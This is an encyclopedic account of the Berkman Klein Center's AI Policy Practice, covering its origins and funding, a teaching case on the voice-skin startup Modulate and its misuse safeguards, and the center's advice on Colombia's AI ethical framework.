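# The Berkman Klein Center's Policy Practice on Artificial Intelligence

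## Where the program came from and how it worked

The Policy Practice on Artificial Intelligence was a program of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society (BKC), a research center at Harvard University. Its staff helped governments, nonprofits and companies turn AI principles into working rules and procedures. These principles are short public statements of values, such as fairness or transparency, that a government, company or international body says should guide AI. The program grew out of closed workshops that BKC held from 2018, and it was most active in 2020 and early 2021, under the name "BKC Policy Practice: AI". BKC later shortened the name and now lists the program as a past project on its *Policy Practice* page.

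BKC is based at Harvard Law School and studies how digital technology affects society. In 2018–2019 it had 35 staff, 15 faculty directors and nearly 200 fellows, faculty associates and affiliates, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *2018-2019 Annual Report*. The center taught an online copyright course, ran a database of takedown notices and, through its Cyberlaw Clinic, supervised law students who did free legal work for clients with technology problems. Advice on AI was one of its many activities and dealt with current problems. In The Harvard Crimson's *Get Smart*, an article on the center's plans for AI research, BKC's director Urs Gasser called his colleagues "less focused on the longer-term risks of 'Big AI'", meaning the humanlike machines of science fiction. They worried more about algorithms and autonomous systems that already affected people.

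### Many principles, few procedures

In early 2018 Jessica Fjeld, assistant director of the Cyberlaw Clinic, felt she was hearing about a new set of AI principles every other day. She kept them in "a clutter of open browser tabs and printouts", as she recalled in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020). The same vocabulary kept recurring, but she could not tell how much the documents had in common or which ones were outliers. To find out, she and her colleagues compared the contents of 36 prominent documents side by side in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, which the Berkman Klein Center published on 15 January 2020. An accompanying chart maps the documents by theme.

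A comparison like this can show how far different sets of principles agree, but not what a hospital or ministry that accepts every theme should do differently.

The best-known set of principles from those years has the same limit, and BKC staff had a hand in it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body that then had 36 member countries. On 22 May 2019, as the center reported in the Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019), 42 countries adopted the OECD's principles on AI. The six from outside the membership were Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). There are five principles:

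- AI should benefit people and the planet, through inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
- Its designers should respect the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and diversity, and build in safeguards such as a way for humans to intervene.
- People should be able to understand outcomes that rest on AI, and to challenge them.
- Systems should work robustly, securely and safely throughout their life cycles, with continual assessment of the risks.
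- Those who develop, deploy or operate AI should answer for its proper functioning.

Gasser and Ryan Budish, a researcher at BKC, were among the many members of the expert group that contributed to this text. The OECD lists both as invited experts, alongside trade union officials, engineers and a representative of the AI company DeepMind. The group also included people from twenty governments. Its members made proposals, which the OECD reviewed and worked into the final wording.

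A ministry that adopts the third principle still has to decide which of its systems need an explanation, who writes it, and what a citizen can do if they disagree. Jessica Cussins Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, described the general problem in *Decision Points in AI Governance* (2020): many people working on AI had a strong sense of "what" they wanted, but "how" to get there had received less attention. Still, the report covers 35 efforts to put principles into practice, as her employer, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, noted in its review of the year.

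Meanwhile, the number of AI principles documents grew. The Notre Dame Technology Ethics Lab's *Ethics in Action Panel*, an account of an April 2021 discussion where Fjeld spoke, cites a United Nations roadmap that counted more than 160 sets of AI principles worldwide. The lab's invitation to the event, *Ethics in Action* (2021), refers to "limited evidence of their impact in practice".

### The Initiative and its money

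BKC could work on this problem because donors had already funded it to study AI. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative was both a research effort and a philanthropic fund, and BKC ran it with the MIT Media Lab, a technology research laboratory. According to Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who later evaluated the Initiative for the research firm Caribou Digital, it had raised $26 million by 2017. Luminate, a philanthropic organization, and the investor Reid Hoffman gave $10 million each, the Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave $1 million.

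The Initiative was active from 2017 to 2022 and awarded about $23 million to 39 institutions. Almost $14.5 million of that went to its two anchor institutions, BKC and the Media Lab, in five awards. BKC received grants for three years, 2017 to 2019, and the Media Lab for two. Etulain and colleagues do not report how much each received.

With this money BKC staff began two kinds of work that the Policy Practice would later combine. The first was advising officials directly. In July 2018 Gasser, Budish and Ashar wrote *Module on Setting the Stage for AI Governance*, a guide for policymakers and regulators, which the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, circulated for comment. Gasser also sat on the Digital Council that advised the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and through it BKC gave input on Germany's national AI strategy, according to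 the Berkman Klein Center's *Year in Review 2018–2019*.

BKC also regularly brought practitioners together in private. Since 2017, its AGTech Forum had invited US state attorneys general and their staffs to Harvard for sessions of several days on privacy, cybersecurity and, later, AI. Thirty-six attorney general offices sent someone to at least one session.

### The closed workshop of November 2018

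In November 2018 BKC tried the closed format with organizations that build or use AI. Ten of them came to a Workshop on AI and Ethics, which BKC hosted with the MIT Media Lab and Princeton's centers for human values and for information technology policy. The workshop was part of the Challenges Forum, a series in which organizations could talk with experts from several disciplines about ethical problems they had met in developing, deploying or using AI. BKC had multinational corporations in mind as well as small startups and nonprofits, according to its *Challenges Forum Workshop on AI and Ethics, November 2018* (2018).

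A company will presumably describe an unsolved problem more freely when no one is going to quote it. But outsiders then learn little, and BKC's notice of the workshop does not name the ten participants. To produce something public from the private meeting, BKC then worked with some of them on case studies and educational resources for engineers, policymakers and students facing similar situations. Its review of the year called this a "pipeline of case studies". Anyone who judges the method from the published cases sees only organizations that agreed to publication, and these may well be the ones with the least to hide.

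According to Etulain and colleagues, the Princeton hosts had also written AI ethics cases and tried some of them out in a graduate seminar with 20 students. BKC's program worked more slowly, and its case study on Modulate, a voice technology startup, came out in January 2021, more than two years after the workshop.

### When the program began, and who paid for it

The Berkman Klein Center (BKC) held closed workshops on AI ethics as early as 2018, but the name "Policy Practice" first appears in dated notices in 2020. On 28 July of that year, the center announced a "new" program called BKC Policy Practice: Digital Pandemic Response. This sister program was to help public and private decision makers with digital tools against COVID-19. The AI program's own page lists work going back to a May 2019 report on young people and AI, but the first entries that mention the program by name date from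 17 December 2020 and concern Colombia. BKC probably filed some older work under the program afterwards, so the list doesn't show when the program started.

The Policy Practice may have begun as the "AI policy clinic" that BKC announced in its 2018–2019 annual report. The clinic was to draw on the contacts the Initiative had built up, and the report proposed a "Policy Clinic model" for putting the center's research, tools and frameworks into practice with public and private partners. This is close to a description of the Policy Practice, and the timing fits, but the connection is an inference. The program's page gives no start date, and BKC's news listings from mid-April to the end of July 2020 contain no launch announcement. BKC also continued to use the word "clinic" for other work, including a 2021 project with the city of Helsinki.

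In the same annual report, BKC wrote that research funding was becoming more project-specific, with smaller awards and greater demands for measurement. The center therefore aimed to become more "agile and modular", with short-lived teams that would form around one problem and then dissolve. The "small, agile teams" of the Policy Practice seem to have come from that thinking.

It is unclear who paid for the program. BKC counted the Challenges Forum among the Initiative's activities, so Initiative money very likely paid for the 2018 workshop. But the center's grants from the Initiative were for 2017 to 2019, and the program appears under its own name only after that. BKC names no funder on the program's page and does not mention whether partners paid. Funding matters more for a program that advised companies than for most academic projects, since readers of its case studies would want to know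 whether the organization studied had helped fund it.

### How an engagement worked

BKC's description of the method is short, but the steps are clear enough.

Companies came to the program with a concrete difficulty in developing, deploying or using a technology responsibly. Public agencies usually wanted help carrying out something already decided, such as a national digital strategy, or working out what general principles required in one sector. BKC names Germany, Thailand and Colombia as countries whose officials it supported in this way.

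The center then put together a small team of Harvard faculty, BKC staff, students, members of the wider BKC community and outside experts. The team and the partner identified the main difficulties together. BKC does not specify who did what, but the students' work may have resembled its pandemic work in the summer of 2020, when law students wrote short briefings on the contact-tracing apps of Switzerland, Germany and Singapore.

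The program was meant to produce what BKC calls "actionable outputs", which range from policy frameworks to open educational resources. Each partner brought its own problem, but BKC wanted the outputs to be replicable and broadly useful. For example, it published the Modulate case with a teaching note and a background primer so that an instructor who had never dealt with the company could run a class on it. In Colombia, the program gathered experts to comment on a government draft and published a summary of what they said.

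The Cyberlaw Clinic, also at BKC, provides legal services in its clients' interests, whereas the Policy Practice helped partners think through a problem and gave them a document written partly for outside readers. BKC's description of the program includes no requirement that partners follow the advice, no later check on whether they did, and no account of how BKC chose among organizations that wanted help.

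Urs Gasser, then BKC's executive director, was the program's senior figure, and Ryan Budish, by then assistant research director, seems to have run it from day to day. These roles are inferred from their work, since the program's page does not state them. Gasser had been the contact person for the Initiative and gave the keynote when Colombia launched its framework. Budish's BKC profile lists the Modulate case, the Colombian roundtable and a consultation for UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, as well as a later move to the technology company Meta. Adam Nagy of BKC and Christopher Bavitz, the Cyberlaw Clinic's managing director, also have the program among their projects. The present contact is Sandra Cortesi, who directed Youth and Media, BKC's project on young people and digital technology. The program's page also lists two faculty associates from the wider community, Lionel Brossi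 and Malavika Jayaram.

### Talks and commentary in 2020

Besides the private engagements, people in and around the program argued publicly about how to apply principles. On 13 March 2020 Budish, Nagy and their colleague Amar Ashar joined a formal comment, filed by the Cyberlaw Clinic (2020), on the US government's draft guidance to federal agencies about regulating AI. Among other things, the draft encouraged agencies to look for ways to reduce barriers to AI adoption.

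On 31 March Fjeld and Budish gave a joint talk, *In Principle and in Practice*, at BKC's first fully virtual Tuesday luncheon. They were paired deliberately, since Fjeld had read dozens of principles documents as an outsider and could describe the field as a whole, while Budish had helped to produce one and could describe how a committee arrives at its wording and what happens when someone tries to implement it. The talk's premise was that a person who wants to use principles needs both kinds of knowledge. BKC does not list the talk among the program's work, although it fairly represents the program's subject.

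Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute gave one of the listed talks on 14 April. Her talk, *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, addressed the gap between European non-discrimination law and AI. According to BKC's announcement, most work on fairness in algorithms had started from an American point of view. If so, a team that adopts a ready-made fairness test may be importing legal assumptions that do not hold where its system runs. Wachter made a broader point of the same kind in an interview with Etulain and colleagues: "There is no tech problem that doesn't have a social problem underneath it". This argument was useful for the Policy Practice because if software could settle what is fair, there would be much less need for teams of lawyers and social scientists to work with each organization in turn.

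The Berkman Klein Center published Budish's own contribution, *AI & the European Commission's Risky Business* (2020), on 12 June. The European Commission was planning to regulate AI by sorting it into "high-risk" and "low-risk" uses. Budish objected that the two categories were vague, and that specialists had argued for decades over how to assess risk when the future is uncertain. He wanted the Commission to keep the idea of risk, but to learn from those debates before committing itself and to take a wider view that included "more qualitative measures". A year later, Budish (2021) returned to the argument in a law journal article, *AI's Risky Business*, and recommended "embracing ambiguity" in its subtitle.

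The European Union kept risk categories at the center of its AI Act, but has been slow to define which systems count as high-risk. In May 2026 the Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines, as the law firm William Fry reported in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The rules that depend on this classification will now not apply until December 2027 for one part and August 2028 for the other. The slow progress gives some support to Budish's complaint about vagueness. It is unclear, though, whether qualitative measures would have been any quicker to agree on, and they might have left companies even less certain of their obligations.

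## A teaching case on the startup Modulate

Budish also co-wrote the program's fullest publication for the private sector, a teaching case called *Skin in the Game*. A teaching case is a written account of a real decision, which students read before debating what they would have done. Budish's co-author, Rachel Gordon, was a research associate at the Harvard Law School Library. The case came out of the closed workshops, and the school's Case Studies Program produced it with BKC. *Skin in the Game* follows Carter Huffman and Mike Pappas, two friends from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded Modulate in 2017. They wanted to sell "voice skins", software that makes a speaker sound like someone else in real time while keeping the words and the delivery.

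The toolkit is a single PDF with three parts. The case study puts students in the founders' place, the teaching note is for the instructor, and the background primer is for readers new to the subject. BKC also posted a recording of the introduction that uses Modulate's voice skins, so a class can hear the product before judging it.

The Berkman Klein Center lists 11 January 2021 as the publication date of *Skin in the Game*. Harvard's repository record for Gordon and Budish gives 6 January 2020. The earlier date is probably a mistake, since the toolkit carries the name "BKC Policy Practice: AI", which does not appear in any dated notice until later in 2020.

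### How a voice skin works

Older voice changers altered the sound as a whole. To imitate Darth Vader, for example, the software cut the high frequencies and kept the low ones. This lost the fine detail that a human vocal tract produces, and the result sounded like a machine. Huffman explained Modulate's approach in *What if you could Photoshop your voice?*, an episode of the podcast Should This Exist?

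The software first extracts the parts of the user's speech that the new voice has to keep, such as the words and the emotion. It then generates audio with the same content in a target voice, which the user picks by label. At the time of the podcast, the training data covered about a hundred speakers, and Modulate needed about 60 minutes of recordings to add another.

A generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other, makes the new voice convincing. Suppose the target is Pappas's voice. One network, the generator, turns Huffman's speech into an imitation of Pappas. The other, which Huffman called the "listener", tries to distinguish the imitation from real recordings of Pappas. This is easy at first, because the pitch is slightly off or the voice isn't nasal enough. Training feeds these differences back to the generator, which adjusts to avoid them.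 The listener also improves, so the generator has to keep getting better. Training ends when the listener can no longer distinguish the imitation from the real recordings.

A generator like this is trained to produce audio that a detector cannot catch. The company therefore can't rely on flaws to reveal its fakes, and has to add a mark if it wants people to be able to identify them.

The network also learns how human voices vary in general and arranges them on a kind of map. A user can choose a point between known voices. Huffman's example was "halfway between Ariana Grande and Barack Obama".

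Working in real time makes the engineering harder because the software cannot wait for the end of a sentence and has to share the player's computer with a game. According to Modulate's *Unlocking the Power of Voice* (2020), the team first got the software working in real time in late 2019, when its members played a game together, each in a different voice.

Converting speech live also makes misuse harder to stop. A suspicious listener can expose a prerecorded fake by asking a question, but a person speaking through a voice skin can answer. And no one can review live speech before others hear it.

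### The founders' position

Huffman and Pappas began working full-time in 2018 with "neither capital nor revenue", as Modulate later put it. They raised $2 million in February 2019 and announced another $4 million in March 2020. Their investors had a clear model in items that change a character's appearance, and voices to match were an obvious next product. Such items were already the main source of revenue for many games, including Fortnite, according to GamesBeat's *Modulate raises $2 million to create customizable ‘voice skins’ for games*.

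The voices that were easiest to sell were also easy to abuse. In an early pitch on Product Hunt, a website where companies present new products, Huffman invited users to sound like "a celebrity; a favorite character; or even a different gender/race".

Gordon and Budish ask how the two founders could move the company forward, keep their technical lead and please their investors while upholding a code of ethics. They stress how small Modulate was. A large company can hire a department to handle misuse, whereas at Modulate time spent on safeguards presumably meant less time for the product. In a staff profile on the company's website, Pappas recalled that he and his colleagues faced ethical questions "with no clear right answer" and stopped trusting their moral intuitions to settle every case.

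Giving up the product would also have had a downside. Trans players wrote to the company saying they wanted a voice that matched who they were, and Simonite's *These Deepfake Voices Can Help Trans Gamers* (2021) described two trans testers trying a range of voices. Modulate also surveyed college-age players of competitive games, and nearly 60% of the women said they might use a voice skin to present as male, mostly to avoid harassment (Modulate, *VoiceWear and Individual Identity*).

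Anita Sarkeesian, a critic of how games depict women, told Should This Exist? that she found this prospect sad: "like, how is that the future?" Pappas agreed, but thought women were better off with the option than without it. Sarkeesian's objection is a strong argument against presenting voice skins as a cure for harassment, but a weaker one for withholding them from women who want them now.

### The safeguards

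Modulate put a watermark in its audio. The software makes tiny changes to timing or frequency in a pattern that a computer can detect. Listeners don't notice these changes, so the watermark doesn't spoil the game. According to Partnership on AI's *How Respeecher enables creative uses of its voice-cloning technology while preventing misuse*, the greatest obstacle for Respeecher, another voice-cloning startup, was disclosure to the audience, because telling people that a voice is synthetic can break the immersion.

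But an inaudible watermark only helps people who have a detector. Ed Primeau, a forensic audio expert, told the podcast that his sister had received a call from someone who sounded exactly like her grandson and demanded money. A grandmother in her position can't check such a call for a watermark, though a bank might be able to.

The watermark also does little to counter false denials. Primeau was working on two cases in which the accused said the voice on a recording was not theirs. Modulate's mark would show that a clip is synthetic, but its absence would not show that a clip is real, since someone could have made it with another company's tool. Pappas conceded that Modulate could not solve this problem alone.

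The company also limited distribution. It worked with game developers and refused to post its software on the code-sharing site GitHub; Huffman called posting it there "a terrible idea". Controlling distribution let Modulate choose its customers and, presumably, cut them off. The main objection is that people with bad intentions could use other tools. IEEE Spectrum's *Forging Voices and Faces* reported that open-source tools for building synthetic voices were already on GitHub, and that startups offered software that could copy a voice from a one-minute recording. But these tools were mostly for making recordings, so a good live voice changer would have added something new. The decision involved little conflict between ethics and profit, because a company that depends on its technology has little reason to give it away.

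Huffman proposed banning abusive players. Games keep a profile for each player, so a platform could notice someone who regularly uses a voice of another gender to harass people. Pappas preferred this to rules about who may use which voice, because he thought that whether a voice is good or bad depends on how and where people use it. Bans leave harmless play alone, but they come only after someone has been abused. They also require the platform to know what players are saying to each other, and Modulate had no product for that in 2019.

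### Working through one decision

The hardest choice was which voices to sell. Modulate had built a Barack Obama skin, as Kotaku reported, and whether to offer it makes a good exercise for a class. Suppose a game studio wants the voice for a comedy game. The founders could:

- sell it to any customer and rely on the watermark;
- sell it after checking what the customer wants it for;
- sell it only to whoever owns the rights to the voice;
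- offer no voices of real people at all.

Relying on the watermark brings in money soonest, but it leaves the person on the other end of a live call unprotected.

According to NBC Boston's *Want to Sound Like Barack Obama?*, Modulate made a practice of checking its customers' purposes. Two founders can discuss this with a studio, but thousands of players may then use the voice, and checking the studio's intentions doesn't establish what those players intend.

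Pappas described the rights-owner rule to VentureFizz. It suits a tiny company, which can check a contract more easily than a motive, and it still leaves investors a business in selling famous voices. However, it is often unclear who owns a voice. *Vocal Identity Under Siege by AI Voice Cloning Technologies* (Lee and Sun, 2026), prompted in part by the resemblance between a ChatGPT voice and Scarlett Johansson's, compares several bodies of law that might protect a voice. A New York federal court issued a 60-page decision on which claims two voice actors could bring against the company Lovo, and the law on training AI with other people's material is still evolving, according to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025). Modulate's map of voices adds another difficulty, because a user could pick a point very near Obama's voice that is not strictly his.

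Leaving out real people avoids most of this but gives up the most eye-catching selling point. Some questions of consent remain, since even an invented voice comes from a system that learned from recordings of real people. *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (2025) describes how voice actors can suffer when others reuse their recordings out of context, and how few have a lawyer or a union to represent them.

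The answer depends on whom the rule is meant to protect. Obama's permission is enough if the aim is to keep Modulate from exploiting him. But it doesn't keep listeners from being fooled, so if the aim is to protect them, leaving out real voices is the better choice. Fooling listeners seems the more serious worry for a live tool. When Modulate launched its skins in Animaze, an app for digital avatars, it offered just two voices, one male and one female, according to The Batch's *Your Voice, Your Choice*.

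### The case in the classroom

Gordon and Budish state that the case does not endorse any approach or business. It is well suited to showing students that safeguards involve trade-offs, and that a rule that sounds fine in a list of principles can fail when a customer asks for a particular voice. It cannot show them which safeguards work, because hardly anyone had used the product when the case came out.

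The case also depended on the company's goodwill. Modulate supplied the voices for the recorded introduction, and a company that gives a university access to its founders and product has some say, at least by refusing, over what becomes public. There is no sign that Gordon and Budish held anything back. But students who take the founders' place start by assuming that the company should exist, and argue about how to run it. An instructor could correct for this by also assigning the podcast, in which the host presented Huffman and Pappas with objections from four outsiders.

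There is no public evidence that anyone has taught with the toolkit. BKC asked users to write in about how they were using it, but no known syllabus or course description includes it. The case also does not seem to be in Harvard Law School's *Harvard Law Case Studies A–Z*, although the school's own program helped produce it. Teachers often use free materials without leaving a public record, so this is only weak evidence that the toolkit went unused.

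### Modulate after the case

Modulate later moved away from voice skins, and its main product became ToxMod, which monitors voice chat in games and flags abuse. The game publisher Activision began using it in Call of Duty in 2023. *Hearing the Problem* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that between late August and October of that year, the number of players exposed to severe abuse fell by about 50%, and retention among players in moderated sessions rose by 28%. Activision and Modulate published these figures themselves. *Hearing the Problem* is also a teaching case, so Modulate has been the subject of at least two.

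On 31 March 2026 the company, which once made synthetic voices, launched a tool that detects them in phone calls. Modulate (2026) advertised the tool as first on a public ranking of such detectors and 578 times cheaper than the next-best model.

The record doesn't show that Modulate put ethics ahead of profit. The company may have changed course simply because game publishers would pay more for moderation than players would for voices. The change also left the original safeguards untested, since the voice skins never seem to have reached a mass market. Others did build the same technology, as Huffman predicted, and this created the demand for the new detector. That gives some support to the argument that one company's restraint could not prevent the harm, but it doesn't show that restraint was pointless.

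The new business also poses a privacy dilemma, because ToxMod has to listen to players' conversations to catch abuse. Many publishers had avoided voice moderation partly because players expected privacy. Pappas discussed the line between safety and surveillance in Earley AI Podcast's *Real-Time Voice Intelligence, Fraud Detection, and AI Guardrails with Mike Pappas* (2026). The company's internal ethics review of risky features has led it to scrap some ideas, according to Modulate's *Ethics*.

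Modulate still uses its voice skins when it hires. In phone interviews, the software makes every applicant sound like the same generic speaker so interviewers cannot guess their age or sex. Pappas had suggested this use on the podcast years earlier. The practice avoids the problem of deception because interviewers know the voice is not the applicant's own.

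## Advising Colombia on its ethical framework for AI

The Policy Practice's best-documented work for a government began with a policy that Colombia had already adopted. In November 2019 the National Council for Economic and Social Policy (CONPES), which sets the country's main economic and social policies, approved a plan for digital transformation and AI. *Ethical Frameworks and Regulatory Governance* (Thoene, García Alonso and Dávila Benavides, 2024) counts four objectives, fourteen lines of action and sixty-two programs in the plan. It also included fourteen principles for developing AI, many of them about creating a market, and the seventh called for an ethical framework. Colombia had signed up to the OECD's principles that May, but the council admitted that the country had not yet introduced regulation, standards or specific measures to follow them up.

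### The draft of August 2020

CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America, commissioned a draft framework for the office of President Iván Duque. Armando Guio Español, a consultant to the bank and a BKC affiliate, wrote it. In *Marco ético para la inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, Guio Español (2020) used BKC's comparison of AI principles documents to identify what different groups wanted. Governments stressed transparency, companies wanted to settle who would be liable, and civil society groups worried most about human rights and discrimination. BKC's research had therefore influenced the draft before the Policy Practice commented on it.

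Guio Español argued for starting with ethics rather than law. He thought principles would disrupt innovation less than regulation, and that experience with them would yield evidence for later rules. He set aside conscious machines as closer to fiction than to the systems then in use. His ten principles were meant for companies as well as public bodies:

- **Transparency:** developers give complete information about a system's design, workings and impact, short of exposing business secrets.
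- **Explanation:** the people a system affects can understand this information.
- **Privacy:** nobody uses personal information or profiles people without their authorization.
- **Human control:** people make the decisions at first, and systems gain autonomy only as the technology matures in Colombia.
- **Security:** systems do not harm people's physical or mental health.
- **Responsibility:** designers, developers and those who deploy a system share liability for damage, unless the evidence shows that only one of them is responsible.
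- **Non-discrimination:** results do not harm a particular group or limit the rights of historically marginalized people.
- **Inclusion:** marginalized groups take part in designing, deploying and evaluating systems.
- **Rights of children and adolescents:** these rights take precedence, and nothing justifies a system that goes against young people's best interests.
- **Social benefit:** each system brings a clear benefit, which can be as modest as lower costs.

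Each principle has three parts, covering data, algorithms and the practices of the people involved. The principle on young people is strictest about their data, which may be used only in activities related to their best interests. Young people should be able to understand algorithms, especially those that affect their development or well-being, and designers should avoid anything that harms minors, above all through bullying or discrimination. On practices, Guio Español wanted young people to have a say in systems meant for them and to help assess the effects. He also called for programs to train them in the technology and its ethics.

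The data rule depends on who decides what is in a child's best interests. A company selling homework software, for example, would presumably argue that its product serves those interests. Guio Español left such questions to each organization because he thought a framework for the whole of society should not specify who was in charge or which method to use.

He also described tools for applying the principles. One was a review of government algorithms, like the one in New Zealand, which found that most agencies had no formal process for checking their algorithms. Others included independent audits, steps for cleaning faulty data, and a test of whether a public body's use of AI is legitimate.

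Guio Español proposed weighing the benefits of explanations against their drawbacks. Requiring a toaster to explain how it determined that the bread was done would be wasteful, but a less accurate system for approving credit may be worth having if people can check that it doesn't discriminate. This test weakens the principle of explanation considerably, since an organization that finds explanations burdensome can use it as an excuse not to provide them. Guio Español also warned that no tool guaranteed success, and he allowed organizations to adopt only the tools that suited them.

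### The roundtable and the launch

The government asked the public for comments through its transparency website and a dedicated mailbox. The consultation ran from the beginning of 2020 to August, according to *Ethical Framework for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in LATINNO's database of democratic innovations in Latin America. Guio Español's draft is dated August 2020, so citizens either had very little time to read it or commented on an earlier version.

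The Policy Practice and the Colombian government held their expert roundtable on 24 November, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A* with Guio Español. More than 25 people from around the world took part. They discussed only the parts of the draft that concerned young people, and how young Colombians could acquire the skills they would need. According to the Center's *BKC Policy Practice on AI Hosts Expert Review*, Ryan Budish facilitated the meeting and Guio Español opened it by presenting the government's aims. Sandra Cortesi, the director of Youth and Media, then moderated the discussion, which started with short statements from a few participants on topics such as designing technology with young people and protecting their privacy.

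Duque presented the draft at a public event, where Urs Gasser gave the keynote and joined the president in conversation. The Berkman Klein Center's *Some Reflections on the Role of Government in Trustworthy AI* places the roundtable before this event. Gasser told the audience that when principles conflict, what a government decides matters, but so does "how we arrive at these value judgments". The draft contained principles that could easily conflict, such as openness and business secrecy, but no procedure for choosing between them.

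BKC published its *Summary Report of Expert Roundtable on Colombia's Draft AI Ethical Framework* on 22 January 2021 and sent it to Guio Español. The report groups the advice into four areas.

The participants wanted the principle on young people to be dynamic and reflect particular contexts. This was reasonable, because the draft treats children and adolescents as one group, although a six-year-old and a sixteen-year-old need different explanations and privacy rules.

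They also asked the government to balance protecting young people, providing for them and empowering them. The draft touched on all three, with limits on data, educational programs and a say in development. But these aims can conflict. A strict limit on data might stop a school from using a tutoring program that helps its students, and a teenager might want to share data that an adult would rather keep private.

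The third area was dialogue among the groups with a stake in how the government carried out the principle. The fourth was legal and policy frameworks to support it. In this area the participants went furthest beyond the draft, since Guio Español had presented ethics as a step before regulation.

### From the draft to the final text

The government adopted the final framework in October 2021. It lists Guio Español, Elena Tamayo Uribe, Pablo Gómez Ayerbe and María Paula Mujica as authors. What others have written about the framework shows two changes from the draft.

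The scope narrowed. Guio Español had written for both the public and private sectors, but a passage quoted in Ulrich Astaiza's *La necesidad de un marco ético y legal obligatorio* (2023) describes the framework as a non-mandatory guide for the national public sector. The number of principles also seems to have fallen from ten to nine. The government probably merged explanation with transparency, since explanation is not a separate item in the table where Thoene and colleagues match the principles with indicators.

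Neither change concerns young people. The roundtable's effect on the wording of the youth principle is unknown, and in its accounts of the project BKC does not identify any sentence that changed because of the roundtable.

The closest thing to evidence of the roundtable's influence is a dashboard the government developed to track AI projects. Under its indicators, project teams should identify effects on children and adolescents, create spaces for hearing their opinions, and produce information for them. This fits the roundtable's advice about empowerment, but the draft had already called for ways to involve young people, so the dashboard could have been the same without the meeting.

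### Guio Español's two roles

Guio Español studied at Harvard Law School in 2015–2016 and was a BKC fellow in 2018–2019, when he worked closely with Youth and Media. According to BKC, this experience "directly shaped" the framework's focus on youth. He said that he could not have worked on the project without being part of the BKC community.

Over time, BKC described itself as having a larger role in the framework. In December 2020 it wrote that it had offered expert feedback on the draft. In August 2022 it wrote that members of a later advisory group, the AI Expert Mission, had taken part in drafting the framework, although none of them is among the four named authors. Later still, BKC wrote on its *Advising Governments* page that "we drafted the Ethical Framework for AI in Colombia". This is accurate only if "we" includes Guio Español as an affiliate, in which case the Policy Practice had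 organized a review of BKC's own work.

This closeness arguably made the advice usable. Experts who send comments to a ministry may never learn whether anyone read them, but here the author was in the meeting and could ask what a suggestion would mean for his text. He knew both the research behind the comments and the officials who would have to accept them. The Policy Practice was also offering help rather than an audit, so it didn't need to be independent of him.

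But the same closeness weakened the roundtable as a review. The youth principle came partly from Guio Español's time with Youth and Media, whose director moderated the discussion of it. A participant who thought the principle was misguided would have had to say so to its author in front of his colleagues. The roundtable also focused on young people and left out some of the most contentious questions, such as whether developers should share liability and whether a voluntary framework was enough.

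The arrangement probably made the draft easier to improve, but the roundtable is not independent evidence that the framework was sound. If the government had published a response to each suggestion, outsiders could have judged how much influence the experts had.

### The AI Expert Mission

In October 2021 Duque's government launched the AI Expert Mission, a group of ten specialists, to help carry out its AI policy. Cortesi directed it, and three other members were affiliated with BKC: Gasser and the faculty associates Malavika Jayaram and Lionel Brossi. The Berkman Klein Center's *BKC Scholars Helped Guide Colombia's AI Policy Implementation* traces the Mission to the Policy Practice and calls Guio Español one of its key designers. The Inter-American Development Bank, CAF and the World Bank supported the work.

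The members met in full four times in nine months and worked in smaller groups on three projects:

- a learning platform in Spanish and English that introduces the public to AI;
- a policy laboratory on gender and the future of work, for which the government signed an agreement with the Bogotá Chamber of Commerce and the business agency iNNpulsa;
- a roadmap for using AI to make Colombia more environmentally sustainable.

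All three had reached a first phase of implementation when the Mission ended in July 2022, according to *Recomendaciones para el desarrollo y fortalecimiento de la IA en Colombia* (Gómez Ayerbe, Mujica and colleagues, 2022). That August, BKC still described the laboratory as something that would bring together fellows and partners.

Gómez Ayerbe and colleagues also set out recommendations from the Mission's discussions. Knowledge of AI was concentrated among too few people, so farmers and students, for example, should have a say in systems meant for agriculture and education. Developers needed data in Colombian Spanish and the country's other languages. Officials should assess an algorithm's impact on the public, or they might lose track of how it reached its decisions.

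Colombia had trained 100,000 programmers in recent years. The Mission's experts welcomed this but questioned the emphasis on programming, warning that these workers might struggle to compete for jobs with programmers elsewhere. They recommended building on the country's strength in creative work and teaching AI within fields such as medicine and law.

The recommendations were meant to inform the national development plan for 2022–2026. But Duque left office in August 2022, weeks after the Mission finished, so the next government, which had not requested the advice, would decide whether to act on it.

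### What researchers made of the framework

The most favorable assessment comes from people who worked on the policy. *The Colombian case*, a paper by Víctor Muñoz, Tamayo and Guio Español from a 2021 research project, called the framework the only policy document in Latin America with concrete tools for applying ethical principles. Guio Español had written the draft, and Tamayo was an author of the final text. Muñoz had reviewed the draft and later ran the president's administrative department. BKC now lists him as a faculty associate. But the paper also says that Colombia needs to go further in practice, and it cites research that found no evidence that codes of ethics change software developers' decisions.

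One of their examples is a national registry in which all public bodies using AI must report their algorithms and the steps they take to follow the principles. The idea came from Amsterdam and Helsinki. However, a duty to report seems inconsistent with a voluntary framework, and an agency with something to hide would be the most likely to stay out.

Thoene and colleagues, who teach at universities in Colombia, had no such role in the policy. They concluded that Colombia promotes self-regulation and follows a "market-oriented" model, in which private companies drive innovation and the state interferes as little as possible. Their main criticism is that the 2019 plan sets goals without specifying who is responsible for reaching them, what instruments they will use, or how progress will be monitored.

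Their study is less independent than it looks, though, because its only interview was with Guio Español. They also analyzed policy documents to guard against bias, and those documents alone are enough to support their criticism. But the study includes no testimony from officials who had to apply the framework or citizens affected by a government algorithm.

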